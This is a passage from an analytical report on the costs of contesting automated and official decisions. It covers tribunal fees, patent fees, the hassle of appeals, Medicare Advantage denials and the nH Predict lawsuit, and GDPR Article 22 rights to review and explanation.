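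The £170 fee in the running example left the reversal rate unchanged, but the success rate in the tribunals fell. One reason may be that claims for unpaid wages are often easy to prove, so the average fell when they disappeared. Judges also reported that determined but misguided claimants paid anyway. Adams and Prassl warn that the mix of cases changed too much for anyone to tell how the fees affected the quality of claims. Still, the figures don't support the idea that the fees kept out weak cases, and the government conceded in court that there was no basis for saying that only stronger ones had remained.

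There may not have been many hopeless cases for fees to remove. Tribunals could already order a claimant who behaved unreasonably to pay the employer's costs, and in 2012–13 they did so in 0.4 per cent of the claims they closed. They could also strike out a claim early or demand a deposit from someone whose case looked weak. A judge has to look at the case before using those powers, whereas a fee applies before anybody has read it.

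### Fees that people can afford but would be foolish to pay

UNISON, a trade union, challenged the fees and lost in two lower courts. The judges accepted that the fees had deterred a great many workers, but said nobody had shown that any particular worker was unable, rather than unwilling, to pay. The Court of Appeal thought it irrelevant whether a claim was a sensible use of someone's money.

In July 2017 all seven Supreme Court judges disagreed with the lower courts. In the main judgment, Lord Reed held that a real risk of shutting people out was enough to make the fees unlawful, and that a fee is affordable only if people can reasonably pay it. One of UNISON's examples was a single mother working as a university secretary on £27,264 a year. The government argued that she could find £390 by spending nothing on clothes, personal goods, social life or alcohol for two months. Lord Reed replied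 that children who outgrow their clothes would still need new ones later, and that workers usually have only three months to file. He also rejected the assumption that the state may make people give up ordinary spending for months to use their rights.

His next point, which matters more for small claims, is that even an easily affordable fee may prevent access to justice if it makes a claim "futile or irrational". No sensible person would pay £390 to recover £500 unless they were almost certain to win, to get the fee back and to receive the award in full. Only about half of successful claimants were paid in full, and about a third got nothing. Some claims, such as those for a written statement of employment terms, involve no money.

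Testing only whether people can afford the fee misses this problem. In the running example, the £170 fee deters 50 people with good £200 claims. They could all be comfortably off, so nobody could point to anyone who was unable to pay.

Lord Reed also criticised the economics behind the scheme. The government's impact assessment had assumed that tribunal claims benefit only the people involved. He answered that employers respect employment rights partly because workers can bring claims, and that one person's case can settle the law for everyone. The government's own written argument cited more than 60 cases that earlier litigants had brought. Shavell's formula for the right fee allows for such benefits to others, but the ministry had valued them at zero.

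The court quashed the fees and treated them as unlawful from the day they began. It also found that the £1,200 fee discriminated indirectly against women, who brought a larger share of the claims it applied to. Ford reports an estimated refund bill of £33 million.

### The government's case for charging

Ministers had argued that most people never use an employment tribunal, so those who do should bear part of the cost. They also wanted to discourage weak claims and encourage settlement. Lord Reed accepted that these aims were legitimate. Six months before the judgment, the Ministry of Justice's *Review of the introduction of fees in the Employment Tribunals* said that the fees had broadly met them. Users were paying £8.5 million to £9 million a year, and more people were using Acas. A minister, Oliver Heald, wrote that many people had chosen not to claim but that there was "nothing to suggest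 they have been prevented from doing so". The Institute of Employment Rights' *Govt says workers only "discouraged" not "prevented" from accessing justice* quotes this with disapproval.

The ministry had expected fees to cover about a third of the tribunals' costs, but after waivers they covered only 13 per cent. Adams and Prassl found that spending on the tribunals fell by only 18 per cent in the first year, although cases fell by 65 per cent, because much of the cost does not depend on the number of cases. The government wrongly told the court that a higher fee always recovers more. In the running example, a £50 fee raises £27,500 from 550 people and a £170 fee raises £85,000 from 500, but a £300 fee raises only £15,000 because just 50 people pay it.

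These objections are weaker against a small fee. In January 2024 the Conservative government proposed a single £55 fee to file a claim. The worker with a 70 per cent chance of winning £600 would still gain £180 on average, even if nobody repaid the fee. Among the 1,000 refusals, a £55 fee would have the same effect as the £50 fee. It would keep out only weak cases if people know how good their case is, but it would stop every £200 claim if they do not.

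The Conservatives lost the 2024 election before introducing the charge. In October 2025 newspapers reported that the Labour government was considering fees again to help pay for the service. David Lammy, the justice secretary, said within days that bringing a claim would remain free (Law Gazette, 2025).

### Why fees worked better for patents

A rise in US patent fees had an effect much closer to what supporters of fees expect. In October 1982 the US Patent and Trademark Office raised its charges for an application, from filing to grant, from about $239 to $800. It also introduced renewal fees, which brought the cost of keeping a patent for its full term to $3,200. Congress did this to raise money, not to improve patents. Yet the rise removed about 10 per cent of the patents in the lowest tenth by quality, according to de Rassenfosse and Jaffe (2018), in *Are patent fees effective at weeding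 out low‐quality patents?*

In a working paper of the same name (de Rassenfosse and Jaffe, 2014), they compared American companies with foreign ones that were extending patents they had already sought at home. The foreign companies had other large costs, such as translation, so the new fees should have mattered less to them. They measured quality by combining how often later patents cited a patent, how many separate claims it made, in how many countries its owner sought protection, and how often the owner renewed it. After the fees rose, the share of low-quality patents fell more among the American companies, where it had not been falling faster before.

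The effect was modest, given that the initial fees had more than tripled. About nine in ten of the worst patents survived. Renewals and foreign filings mainly reflect a patent's value to its owner, and citations reflect its importance to others. None of the four quality measures directly tests whether the patent office should have granted the patent.

That helps explain the contrast with the tribunals. In both cases the fee deterred people who had little to gain. A patent that brings its owner little is often for a minor invention, so society loses little if nobody applies for it. But a claim for £300 in unpaid wages can be entirely justified. A fee that improves the quality of patent applications can therefore deter workers with small but valid claims.

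Applicants also differ in what they know. A company that files dozens of applications learns which kinds succeed and which make money, so it can drop the least promising. In the published study, the effect was concentrated in companies with more than 20 patents, which fits this explanation. But the working paper first put the effect at 16 to 17 per cent and found the strongest response among companies with few patents. A revised version put it at 14 per cent and found the clearest effect among companies with many. The evidence that fees screen patents is firmer than the evidence about which applicants respond.

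A dismissed worker usually has one claim and no earlier ones to learn from. Employment law is complicated, and legal aid does not generally cover it. Until 2013, a worker who suspected discrimination could send the employer a formal questionnaire before filing, which helped to show how strong the case was. The government abolished that procedure the same year it introduced fees, so workers had to start paying to file just as it became harder for them to judge whether a claim would succeed.

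Both sorts of people contest automated decisions. A hospital that sends an insurer hundreds of requests a month can learn which refusals reviewers tend to reverse, and a modest fee might lead it to drop its weakest challenges. A patient with one refusal and a vague letter is much more like the worker. A single fee for everyone would probably screen out weak cases fairly well among hospitals but badly among patients.

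### Making the loser pay

Some legal systems instead make the loser pay the winner's legal costs. In theory this encourages people with strong cases and deters those with weak ones, but the evidence from real courts is less clear. Alaska is the only US state that routinely makes the loser pay part of the winner's lawyers' fees. *Rule 82 and Tort Reform* (Rennie, 2012) compared civil cases in Alaska's federal court between 1997 and 2010 with those in similar districts and found no significant difference in how many people filed.

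England's specialist court for smaller patent and copyright disputes instead reduced the financial risk of losing. In 2010 it set a £50,000 cap on the costs a winner could recover from the loser, which had previously been unlimited. *The Effect of Fee Shifting on Litigation* (Helmers, Lefouili and colleagues, 2021) used more than 2,000 case files to compare this court with the High Court, which had no cap. After the change, more people filed patent cases. Smaller claimants settled more often, and those who did not settle won less often. Some of the new claimants had presumably stayed away for fear of the bill. The lower success rate could mean that weaker cases were coming in, or that defendants with a poor defence were now settling.

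Most parties in these disputes had lawyers. For someone contesting a £200 refusal, a loser-pays rule could be worse than any of the fees in the example. If losing meant paying £1,000 towards the agency's legal costs, a person with an 80 per cent chance of winning would lose £50 on average by filing. Many US laws avoid this by letting successful claimants recover their legal costs without making unsuccessful ones pay the other side's.

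### Refunds, scaled fees and waivers

Several changes to a flat fee would reduce the harm it did in the tribunals. The table shows their effect on the 1,000 refusals, again assuming that people know whether their refusal was wrong. The last row also assumes that one person in five is poor enough for a waiver.

| Fee | Cases | Real corrections | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals left standing | Fees kept |
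|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £170, never returned | 500 | 40 | 45 | 60 | £85,000 |
| £170, returned to winners | 550 | 80 | 45 | 20 | £72,250 |
| £300, returned to winners | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 | £6,000 |
| A fifth of the stake, never returned | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 | £22,000 |
| £170, waived for one person in five | 600 | 48 | 54 | 52 | £68,000 |

Returning the fee to winners makes filing cheaper for people with stronger cases. Someone with an 80 per cent chance of winning can expect to lose £34 of a £170 fee, while someone with a 10 per cent chance can expect to lose £153. All 50 people whom the agency wrongly refused £200 now file, since they can expect to win £160 for £44 in fees and effort. The 450 people whom it rightly refused £200 do not file. Those whom it rightly refused £2,000 still file, because they can expect to win £200 for £163 in fees and effort. The reviewers hear 550 cases and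 make the same 80 corrections as they would if filing were free.

A single refundable fee of between about £212 and £750 can separate all the good cases from all the bad ones, which no single non-refundable fee could do. But people still have to find the money first, and they would need confidence to put down £300 to recover £200. Refunds also help very little when people cannot judge their chances. If everyone assumes the average chance of 17 per cent, any refundable fee above £29 stops all the small claims, compared with £24 for a non-refundable fee.

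It also matters who pays the refund. A worker who won at the tribunal could usually get an order for the employer to repay the fees, but got the money back only if the employer obeyed. If the tribunal refunded the fees itself, workers would not face this risk. The tribunal could then recover the money from the employer, which would be one way to charge the side that made the mistake. An agency that reviews its own refusals should not keep the fees of people who lose, because it would earn £170 each time it rejected a challenge.

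A fee that rises with the stake avoids shutting out small claims. In England's county courts in 2017, a claim of up to £300 cost £50 to file online, and the fee rose in steps to £745 for claims between £5,000 and £10,000. In the running example, any non-refundable fee between about 10 and 75 per cent of the stake separates the good cases from the bad. Deposits can also rise with the stake.

A fee can be scaled to the stake only if somebody can put a figure on the stake. A worker who wants proper rest breaks, or a person who wants a platform to restore a deleted post, has no sum to scale the fee to. Estimates can also go wrong. Lord Reed cited a Bulgarian case, Stankov, in which a man had to pay a court fee equal to 90 per cent of the compensation he had won. The fee was based on the amount he had claimed, which was far more than he won because the likely award was hard to predict. The European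 Court of Human Rights held that the fee violated his right to a court, even though he could pay it.

Waivers are meant to protect people who cannot afford a fee. In the running example, they restore only 8 of the 40 corrections that the £170 fee prevents. The other 32 would have gone to people who could pay but would lose money by doing so. A waiver also brings back the weak claims of everyone who qualifies, because they can file for free again.

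The British waivers reached far fewer people than the government had planned. It had predicted that 24 per cent of claimants would pay nothing and another 53 per cent would pay a reduced fee, but by 2016 only about 29 per cent were getting any help. Under the savings rule, a woman made redundant because of her sex lost any right to a waiver if her redundancy payment came to £3,000, even if she had no job and no other money. The minister could also waive fees in exceptional circumstances, but staff were told that difficulty paying was not enough. In the year to June 2016 the ministry used this power 31 times, while workers filed 86,130 claims.

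## Effort and delay: why most refusals are never appealed

Patients pay no fee to appeal when a Medicare Advantage insurer refuses to cover a treatment. These private insurers run health plans for 33 million older and disabled Americans, in place of the government's own Medicare cover. In 2024 they fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, and patients and their doctors appealed only 11.5 per cent of those refusals, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF. Four out of five appeals succeeded at least in part.

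Time and trouble discourage appeals just as a fee does. In the example of the 1,000 refusals, the agency could replace the £50 fee with a longer form that took each person another £50 worth of time. The same 450 people with weak cases would not appeal, and reviewers would correct the same 80 errors. But instead of paying £27,500 in fees, the people who appealed would spend £27,500 worth of time filling in forms, which would benefit nobody.

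An agency that considers only its own budget might still choose the longer form. Ministers had to defend the tribunal fees in parliament and in court, whereas HMRC went from 14 questions to 73 without a trial.

### When hassle selects the right people

Some economists think the benefits of hassle can outweigh the burden. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, gave the name *ordeals* to burdens that people must bear to qualify for a benefit and that help nobody else. Suppose one person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a payment and another only 10, and the government cannot tell them apart. A tedious procedure that takes 11 units of wellbeing from anyone who completes it deters the second person and leaves the first 89 units better off. The government can then afford to pay the first person more.

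Ordeals work better still if they are less of a burden on the people who need the benefit most. Nichols and Zeckhauser give an example from Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, which would pay for the care of a little girl with viral encephalitis only while she stayed in hospital. She preferred to be at home, and President Reagan had the rule waived for her. They did not object to the exception, but they defended the rule because most very ill patients want to be in hospital anyway, so the requirement is little burden on them but deters people who need care less.

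The argument depends on a condition that Nichols and Zeckhauser state, that the ordeal must burden the wrong applicants substantially more than the right ones. Time seems to meet this condition, because an hour is worth more to someone on a high wage. Suppose an appeal over £200 has an 80 per cent chance of success, so it is worth £160, and the paperwork takes five hours. Someone who values an hour at £10 files, because the paperwork takes £50 of their time, but someone who values an hour at £40 doesn't, because it would take £200.

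But people also differ in how long the paperwork takes them. If the lower-paid person struggles with official language and needs 18 hours, while the higher-paid person fills in forms for a living and needs three, the appeal costs them £180 and £120 respectively. Now the higher-paid person files and the lower-paid person gives up, the reverse of the earlier outcome.

Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted benefits to reach the people who needed them most, but appeals should serve everyone the operator wrongly refused, rich or poor. Pure tedium, such as a long wait on the phone, burdens these people as much as anyone else. It deters people with weak cases only because they have less to win. A request for proof can separate strong cases from weak ones better, since someone who really flew home from Vienna can usually find something that shows it, while someone who stayed abroad would have to forge it.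 Even so, honest people sometimes lack the proof, as James Willis did.

### Who gives up when applying gets harder

Economists have tested ordeals mostly on applications for benefits, not on appeals, but in both cases people decide whether paperwork with an uncertain outcome is worth their while.

*Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) examines the effects of closing 118 local offices of the US Social Security Administration. Staff at these offices help people apply for disability benefits but do not judge whether an applicant is disabled, so a closure made applying harder without changing who decided the claim. The paper compares areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later.

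Applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10 per cent. If the extra trouble had mainly put off people with weak claims, the number of people who received benefits would have fallen by less than that. It fell by 16 per cent. As a test of whether hassle improves selection, Deshpande and Li divide what remains of the recipients by what remains of the applications, and a result above 1 means that selection improved:

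(1 − 0.16) ÷ (1 − 0.10) = 0.93

An affected postal area lost 3.3 applications and 2.6 successful claims every three months. That implies nearly four in five of the lost applications would have succeeded, compared with about half of all applications. The true share may be a little lower, because some people with good claims probably still applied but, with less help after the closures, sent in worse applications and failed.

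The closures most affected people with little education, low earnings and moderately severe conditions. The closures added only about ten minutes to the drive to the nearest open office and about five to the wait at the counter. People who dropped out behaved as if an hour of their time were worth $100, far more than most of them could have earned. Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures' social costs were 5.4 times their benefits, though the benefits exceed the costs assuming only the most severely disabled people deserve support.

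An experiment on food assistance seems at first to show the opposite. *Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) studied about 30,000 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US scheme formerly known as food stamps, but did not receive it. The researchers split them at random into three equal groups. The first group got nothing new. The second got a letter, and usually a reminder postcard, with a state phone number to call. The third got nearly the same letter, but the number led to a charity whose staff filled in the application, helped to collect the documents and dealt with follow-up questions.

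Nine months later, 6 per cent of the first group had enrolled, compared with 11 per cent of those who got only the letter and 18 per cent of those who could also get help. The additional enrollees were less needy than those who enrolled unprompted. They had higher incomes and fewer illnesses, and were more likely to be white and to speak English as their first language. In this case, hassle and ignorance had kept out the better-off among the eligible, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would predict.

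However, the experiment only changed the behaviour of people who responded to a letter. About 70 per cent of those who received one never called, and they looked needier than the callers. The more important result for appeals is that about three quarters of applications succeeded in all three groups. Easier paperwork brought in many more people, and they were as likely to be eligible as those who had managed on their own, so the hassle had kept out roughly equal shares of valid and invalid applications.

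*Ordeal Mechanisms In Targeting*, a field experiment in 400 Indonesian villages, tested the effect of making families apply in person for a cash benefit. The government normally enrolled families automatically if they passed a test of their assets. According to Deshpande and Li, requiring in-person applications in some villages mostly screened out richer households. Applying in person takes time but no skill with forms, which may be why the poor coped with it better than with American disability paperwork.

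Most appeals require people to read a decision, work out what is wrong with it and answer in writing. That is much closer to the disability paperwork than to queuing in a village, so effort probably screens appeals badly too, because people who find forms hard drop out whatever the merit of their case.

### Four million denials

Patients and doctors appealed 115 of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024, and insurers reversed 93 of those in whole or in part. Nobody contested the other 885. If only about 100 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, as in the example of the agency, appeals corrected nearly all of them. If the uncontested refusals were wrong as often as the contested ones, about 800 were wrong and some 700 patients went without cover they were due. Across 4.1 million refusals, the two estimates of wrong refusals differ by almost three million. The figures do not show which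 estimate is closer to the truth.

A reversal also does not prove that the original refusal was careless. At this stage the insurer reviews its own decision, and KFF notes that the doctor's first request may have lacked a document that the appeal supplied. In that case the insurer could have been right both to refuse the first request and to approve the appeal. The patient faces the same delay either way. The insurers report how many requests they refused and how the appeals ended, but in 2024 they did not have to break these figures down by type of treatment. Nobody can therefore check whether patients contest cheap items less often than expensive ones, as the filing condition predicts.

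The evidence is mixed on whether appeals succeed more often where fewer people appeal. They might, if only those with the clearest cases take the trouble, and traditional Medicare, the government's own cover, offers some support for this. In 2022 patients and suppliers appealed only 1.5 per cent of refusals of medical equipment and supplies, such as powered wheelchairs, and won 64 per cent of those appeals. They appealed nearly 20 per cent of refusals of non-emergency ambulance journeys and won 26 per cent of those. But among the private insurers, Kaiser had the lowest share of refusals appealed, 1.6 per cent, and also reversed the smallest share on appeal, 51 per cent. Kaiser runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, who may settle many disagreements before they become refusals.

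Because so few patients appeal, insurers also have little reason to be careful. If an insurer wrongly refuses a $1,000 treatment and the patient is no more likely to appeal than average, the insurer ends up paying for it 9.3 per cent of the time. The refusal therefore costs the insurer $93 on average, plus the cost of handling appeals.

### What a court has decided about nH Predict

The best-known lawsuit over automated refusals concerns patients who have left hospital but still need nursing or rehabilitation. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, paid for about 19 days of his care, then stopped. His family disagreed with the decision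 and paid for his care themselves for nearly a year, until he died.

In November 2023 his estate and others sued the company, alleging that it let a program called nH Predict take the place of doctors. The program predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. The health news site STAT had reported that managers told staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. UnitedHealth has said that it uses the tool only as "a guide", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

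The 90 per cent error rate that news reports and social media posts often attribute to nH Predict is a reversal rate for refusals that patients appealed. As Potter explains, it comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90 per cent of those refusals were reversed and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. If both numbers are right, the successful appeals show almost nothing about the other 998 patients in every 1,000. The 0.2 per cent is also an eighth of the lowest share that KFF found at any large insurer. The complaint covers only care after hospital, and earlier years, so the two figures probably measure different things, but the gap is still a reason not to rely on the 0.2 per cent.

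In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim held that federal law ruled out most of the patients' claims against UnitedHealth. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that goes with a contract, because the company's policy documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case now depends on whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, so neither a win nor a loss for the patients would necessarily establish how many refusals were medically wrong.

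The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) shows how hard it is even for a group of patients with lawyers to find out how such a tool behaves. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers intended it to do, how the company oversees it and how the company rewards the staff who recommend when care should end. She did not order the release of the tool's data, rules or source code, which an outside expert would need to test its accuracy. She also cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using the tool in 2019. That rise doesn't show whether the additional refusals were wrong. UnitedHealth disputes that nH Predict decides what it covers, calling the idea a "faulty premise",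 and Elkins left that question for later.

By mid-September 2026, Georgetown Law's list of filings included no ruling on the merits or on whether the patients may sue on behalf of everyone affected. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case should be ready for trial in December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's fall.

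Delay is itself a burden, and it falls hardest on the people who most need what the operator refused. A patient in a nursing home who disputes a refusal has to pay by the day, go home or hope for a quick answer. A patient who goes home never gets the care, and the insurer never has to pay for it, even if a reviewer would have reversed the refusal a month later. Only a family that can afford to keep paying, as Lokken's did for a time, has expenses to recover if its appeal succeeds.

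### When the letter costs nothing

A chatbot can now turn a refusal letter and a few notes into a competent appeal within minutes. It can also explain the jargon and find a policy clause the insurer seems to have overlooked. This removes much of the effort that kept people from appealing, but someone still has to open the letter, get records from the doctor and wait for an answer.

Whether weak appeals would then overwhelm the strong ones depends on whom the effort had been deterring. The charity workers in Pennsylvania gave people roughly the help an AI assistant gives with a form, and the success rate stayed at 75 per cent. In Medicare Advantage, the share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5 per cent in 2019 to 11.5 per cent in 2024, and insurers reversed more than 80 per cent of appeals in every one of those years. The insurers and the treatments they refused also changed over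 that time, and KFF does not say what caused the rise. Still, if the people who held back had mostly had weak cases, the reversal rate should have fallen as more of them appealed.

At some point it would drop. The table uses the same 1,000 refusals but replaces the £10 of effort with larger and smaller amounts. There is no fee, people know whether their refusal was wrong, and each review costs the agency £100.

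| Effort per appeal | Cases | Real corrections | Wrong approvals | Value of people's time | Cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £180 | 500 | 40 | 45 | £90,000 | £50,000 |
| £60 | 550 | 80 | 45 | £33,000 | £55,000 |
| £1 | 1,000 | 80 | 90 | £1,000 | £100,000 |

If appealing used to take £180 worth of effort, the chatbot clearly helps. Reviewers correct twice as many errors, and the combined cost of people's time and reviews falls from £140,000 to £101,000, although wrong approvals also double. If appealing took only £60 worth of effort, the chatbot adds 450 weak appeals and no corrections. People save £32,000 worth of time, but the agency spends another £45,000. The same technology can therefore help where the form is difficult and do harm where it is short.

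The case for making appeal letters easier to write is stronger when refusals come without clear reasons. If people cannot judge their case, £60 of effort deters everyone with a £200 claim from appealing, just as a fee did, including the 50 people whom the agency wrongly refused. When the effort falls to £1, they all appeal, and reviewers correct 40 of those 50 refusals. Reviewers also receive more weak appeals, but they find errors that the people affected could not recognise themselves.

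Chatbots should be most useful to people who have a good case but write badly or do not speak the language well, and who used to send a clumsy letter or none. People who always wrote good letters lose an advantage. Reviewers can no longer take a well-written letter as a sign that its writer is serious and has checked the facts. The letter may also cite a rule or medical study that the chatbot made up, which takes longer to check than it took to write. Volunteers who maintain software have had the same trouble with AI-written bug reports. Professional firms and hospitals also gain, since they can now contest every refusal instead of only the most valuable ones. The people least likely to gain are those like the 70 per cent in Pennsylvania who never rang the number, because someone who does not answer a letter is unlikely to show it to a chatbot.

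If the agency does nothing, a queue will replace effort as the deterrent to appeals. Suppose it can review 550 appeals a month and receives 1,000. The backlog grows by 450 a month, and after half a year anyone who files must wait nearly five months. Deshpande and Li attributed 54 per cent of the fall in disability applications to crowding at the neighbouring offices and only 4 per cent to the longer drive. A queue is a worse screen than a form, because people with strong cases wait as long as everyone else and those who urgently need the money or the treatment drop out first.

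Operators and reviewers have better ways to respond to a flood of appeals. They could charge the professional representatives who file in bulk and leave individuals alone. They could start by checking the facts that settle most cases, as HMRC eventually did with its payroll records. This costs little per appeal, however many arrive. They could also use AI to sort appeals, though a tool trained on past reversals would learn to favour the kinds of people who used to appeal. Or they could require more documents, which works where wrongly refused people have them and others do not. But a chatbot that helps someone write an appeal letter doesn't make a doctor's note any easier to get, so requiring more evidence could bring back most of the effort that appealing used to take.

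A higher volume of appeals may also change how operators decide. An insurer that reverses four appeals in five is mostly paying for reviews that end in approving treatment it could have approved at first. With few appeals, it can ignore that cost. If patients contested half of its refusals and won as often as they do now, the wrongly refused $1,000 treatment would cost it about $400 on average instead of $93, plus the cost of reviewing half of its refusals. Approving doubtful requests straight away would then often cost less, and it would save both sides the letters.

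## Article 22 of the GDPR: a free challenge and the right to reasons

A chatbot can write an appeal letter, but it cannot explain a refusal if the operator never gave a reason. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, people can contest some automated decisions without paying a fee and can ask how the system reached them. Article 22 covers the decisions, Article 12 the fees and Article 15 the information.

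### Which decisions the right covers

Article 22 applies to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for someone or affects them to a similar degree. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An operator may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats Article 22 as a ban with exceptions, so operators must obey it even if nobody complains.

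The word "solely" may let operators avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each decision. If all 1,000 people in the running example asked for a review and each review cost £100, the agency would pay £100,000. If an employee on £20 an hour instead spent five minutes approving each refusal before it went out, the agency would pay less than £1,700 and could say that a human had decided. European regulators do not accept token approval, and their guidelines require someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. But the refused person cannot easily find out how long the employee spent on the file.

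A German case tested another way to avoid Article 22. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. If the courts had accepted this argument, she would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender did not know how the score worked.

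The CJEU closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The ban therefore applies to the agency unless an exception covers it, and the person can ask the agency for reasons.

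The SCHUFA judgment leaves open how closely a lender must follow a score for Article 22 to apply. Lenders could range from a bank that almost always follows the score to a loan officer who reads the whole file and often disagrees with it. HMRC would have been hard to place between the two, because it said that staff made the decisions, but they suspended payment in every enquiry it opened from the travel data. British courts may consider the judgment but are not bound by it, because the CJEU issued it after the UK left the EU.

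### What the person can ask for

When an operator relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must contain safeguards, and the CJEU held that these must include the same rights.

Article 22 does not require the reviewer to be someone who had no part in the original decision, or the operator to pause the decision during the review. It sets no deadline, but Article 12 requires the operator to report what it has done within a month, or within three months if the request is complicated.

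Article 22 also does not create an outside reviewer. People can complain to a data protection authority or go to court, but both mainly examine whether the operator broke the GDPR. A bank that gives an applicant a proper human review and still wrongly judges her a bad risk may have complied with the GDPR. In the running example, the authority could make the agency carry out the missing reviews, but might have no power to decide who should get the £2,000.

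### Free unless the operator can prove abuse

Under Article 12(5), operators must handle these requests free of charge unless a request is "manifestly unfounded" or "excessive". The GDPR does not define either term (privacyworld.blog, *European court rules on when first access requests may be excessive*, 2026). The operator may refuse to act on such a request or charge a reasonable fee for its administrative costs, but it must show that one of the two exceptions applies.

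In effect, contesting a decision is free, with a penalty for abuse. Unlike a deposit, which people lose if they are wrong, the penalty does not apply to someone who contests a refusal in good faith and loses. In the running example, a person whom the agency rightly refused still has a 10 per cent chance of winning, so the agency could hardly call the request manifestly unfounded. All 1,000 people would therefore file.

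The CJEU considered what counts as abuse in a case involving Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Germany. A man living in Austria signed up for the company's newsletter and 13 days later asked for a copy of his data. The company refused, citing reports that he did the same to many firms and then claimed compensation. He demanded at least €1,000. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *A request for access to one's own personal data* (2026), even a first request can be excessive if the operator proves that its real purpose was to create a claim for compensation.

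A record of many requests followed by claims can count as evidence, though the number of requests is not decisive. The court also looks at whether the person had to provide the data, why they did so and how soon they asked for it back. Operators can rely on this exception only in exceptional cases, according to the CJEU's *Monthly Case Law Digest March 2026* (2026).

The ruling should not worry someone who wants to know why an agency refused them. In 2023 the same court had held that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of his medical records even if he wanted them for a claim against his dentist. A person collecting evidence for an appeal is in much the same position.

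The Brillen Rottler judgment also gives operators some reason to answer access requests. It confirmed that people can claim compensation for harm caused solely by a refusal of access, including uncertainty about whether a company is using their data. They must prove that they suffered the harm and were not its main cause. Few people would go to court over this, so the threat to any one operator is small.

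### How much explanation an operator owes

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes her attempts to find out why. The credit agency said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

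In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had not explained enough. The agency supplied nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done its duty. CK took the city to court. A court-appointed expert thought CK needed the data used, the formula, the value given to each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores that the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's answer.

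The Austrian court asked the CJEU how much of this the law required. In February 2025 the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the operator actually applied to their data, mainly so that they can contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. Operators must explain the decision even when the system is complex. The CJEU suggested that it may be enough to say how different data would have changed the result.

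Suppose the agency in the running example writes: "We recorded your monthly income as £1,450. We would have paid your claim if it had been below £1,200." A claimant who earns £1,100 knows from this that the refusal was wrong and which payslip will prove it, while one who does earn £1,450 can see that an appeal on the facts is hopeless. The letter reveals little about the software and is much easier to use than the formula.

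But a short explanation like this does not help if the £1,200 limit is wrong because a programmer misread the law. The explanation can also be false. CK's case shows how that could happen, since the agency's account of her score did not match the refusal. The CJEU held that the agency must explain the difference, but a person who receives a plausible but false explanation has no reason to ask for more.

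Operators often refuse to explain decisions, claiming that their methods are trade secrets. *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?* (Pursuit, University of Melbourne, 2021) describes how seven Houston teachers and their union took legal action in 2014 over software that scored teachers' performance. Its maker kept the equations and source code secret, so the teachers could not tell how the software had calculated the scores behind their dismissals.

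Under EU law, an operator that withholds information as a business secret must show it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the person's interest against the operator's and decides how much to disclose. The CJEU also held that a national law cannot rule out access in general whenever a business secret is involved, as an Austrian law did. This procedure keeps real secrets from competitors, but the person has to take the dispute to an authority or a court to get any of the withheld information.

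CK paid no fee for her request, but her dispute was over a phone contract worth €120 a year, and the CJEU's answer came more than five years after the Austrian court had ruled in her favour. Hardly anyone would persist that long for so little money. Most of the benefit went to other people, who can now rely on the judgment. Shavell wanted to close this gap between private and public benefit with a reward.

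### What reasons are worth in the running example

If the refusal letters are too vague for people to judge their own cases, everyone again assumes a 17 per cent chance of winning. Suppose the agency then asks for a deposit of 15 per cent of the stake, which it refunds to people who win.

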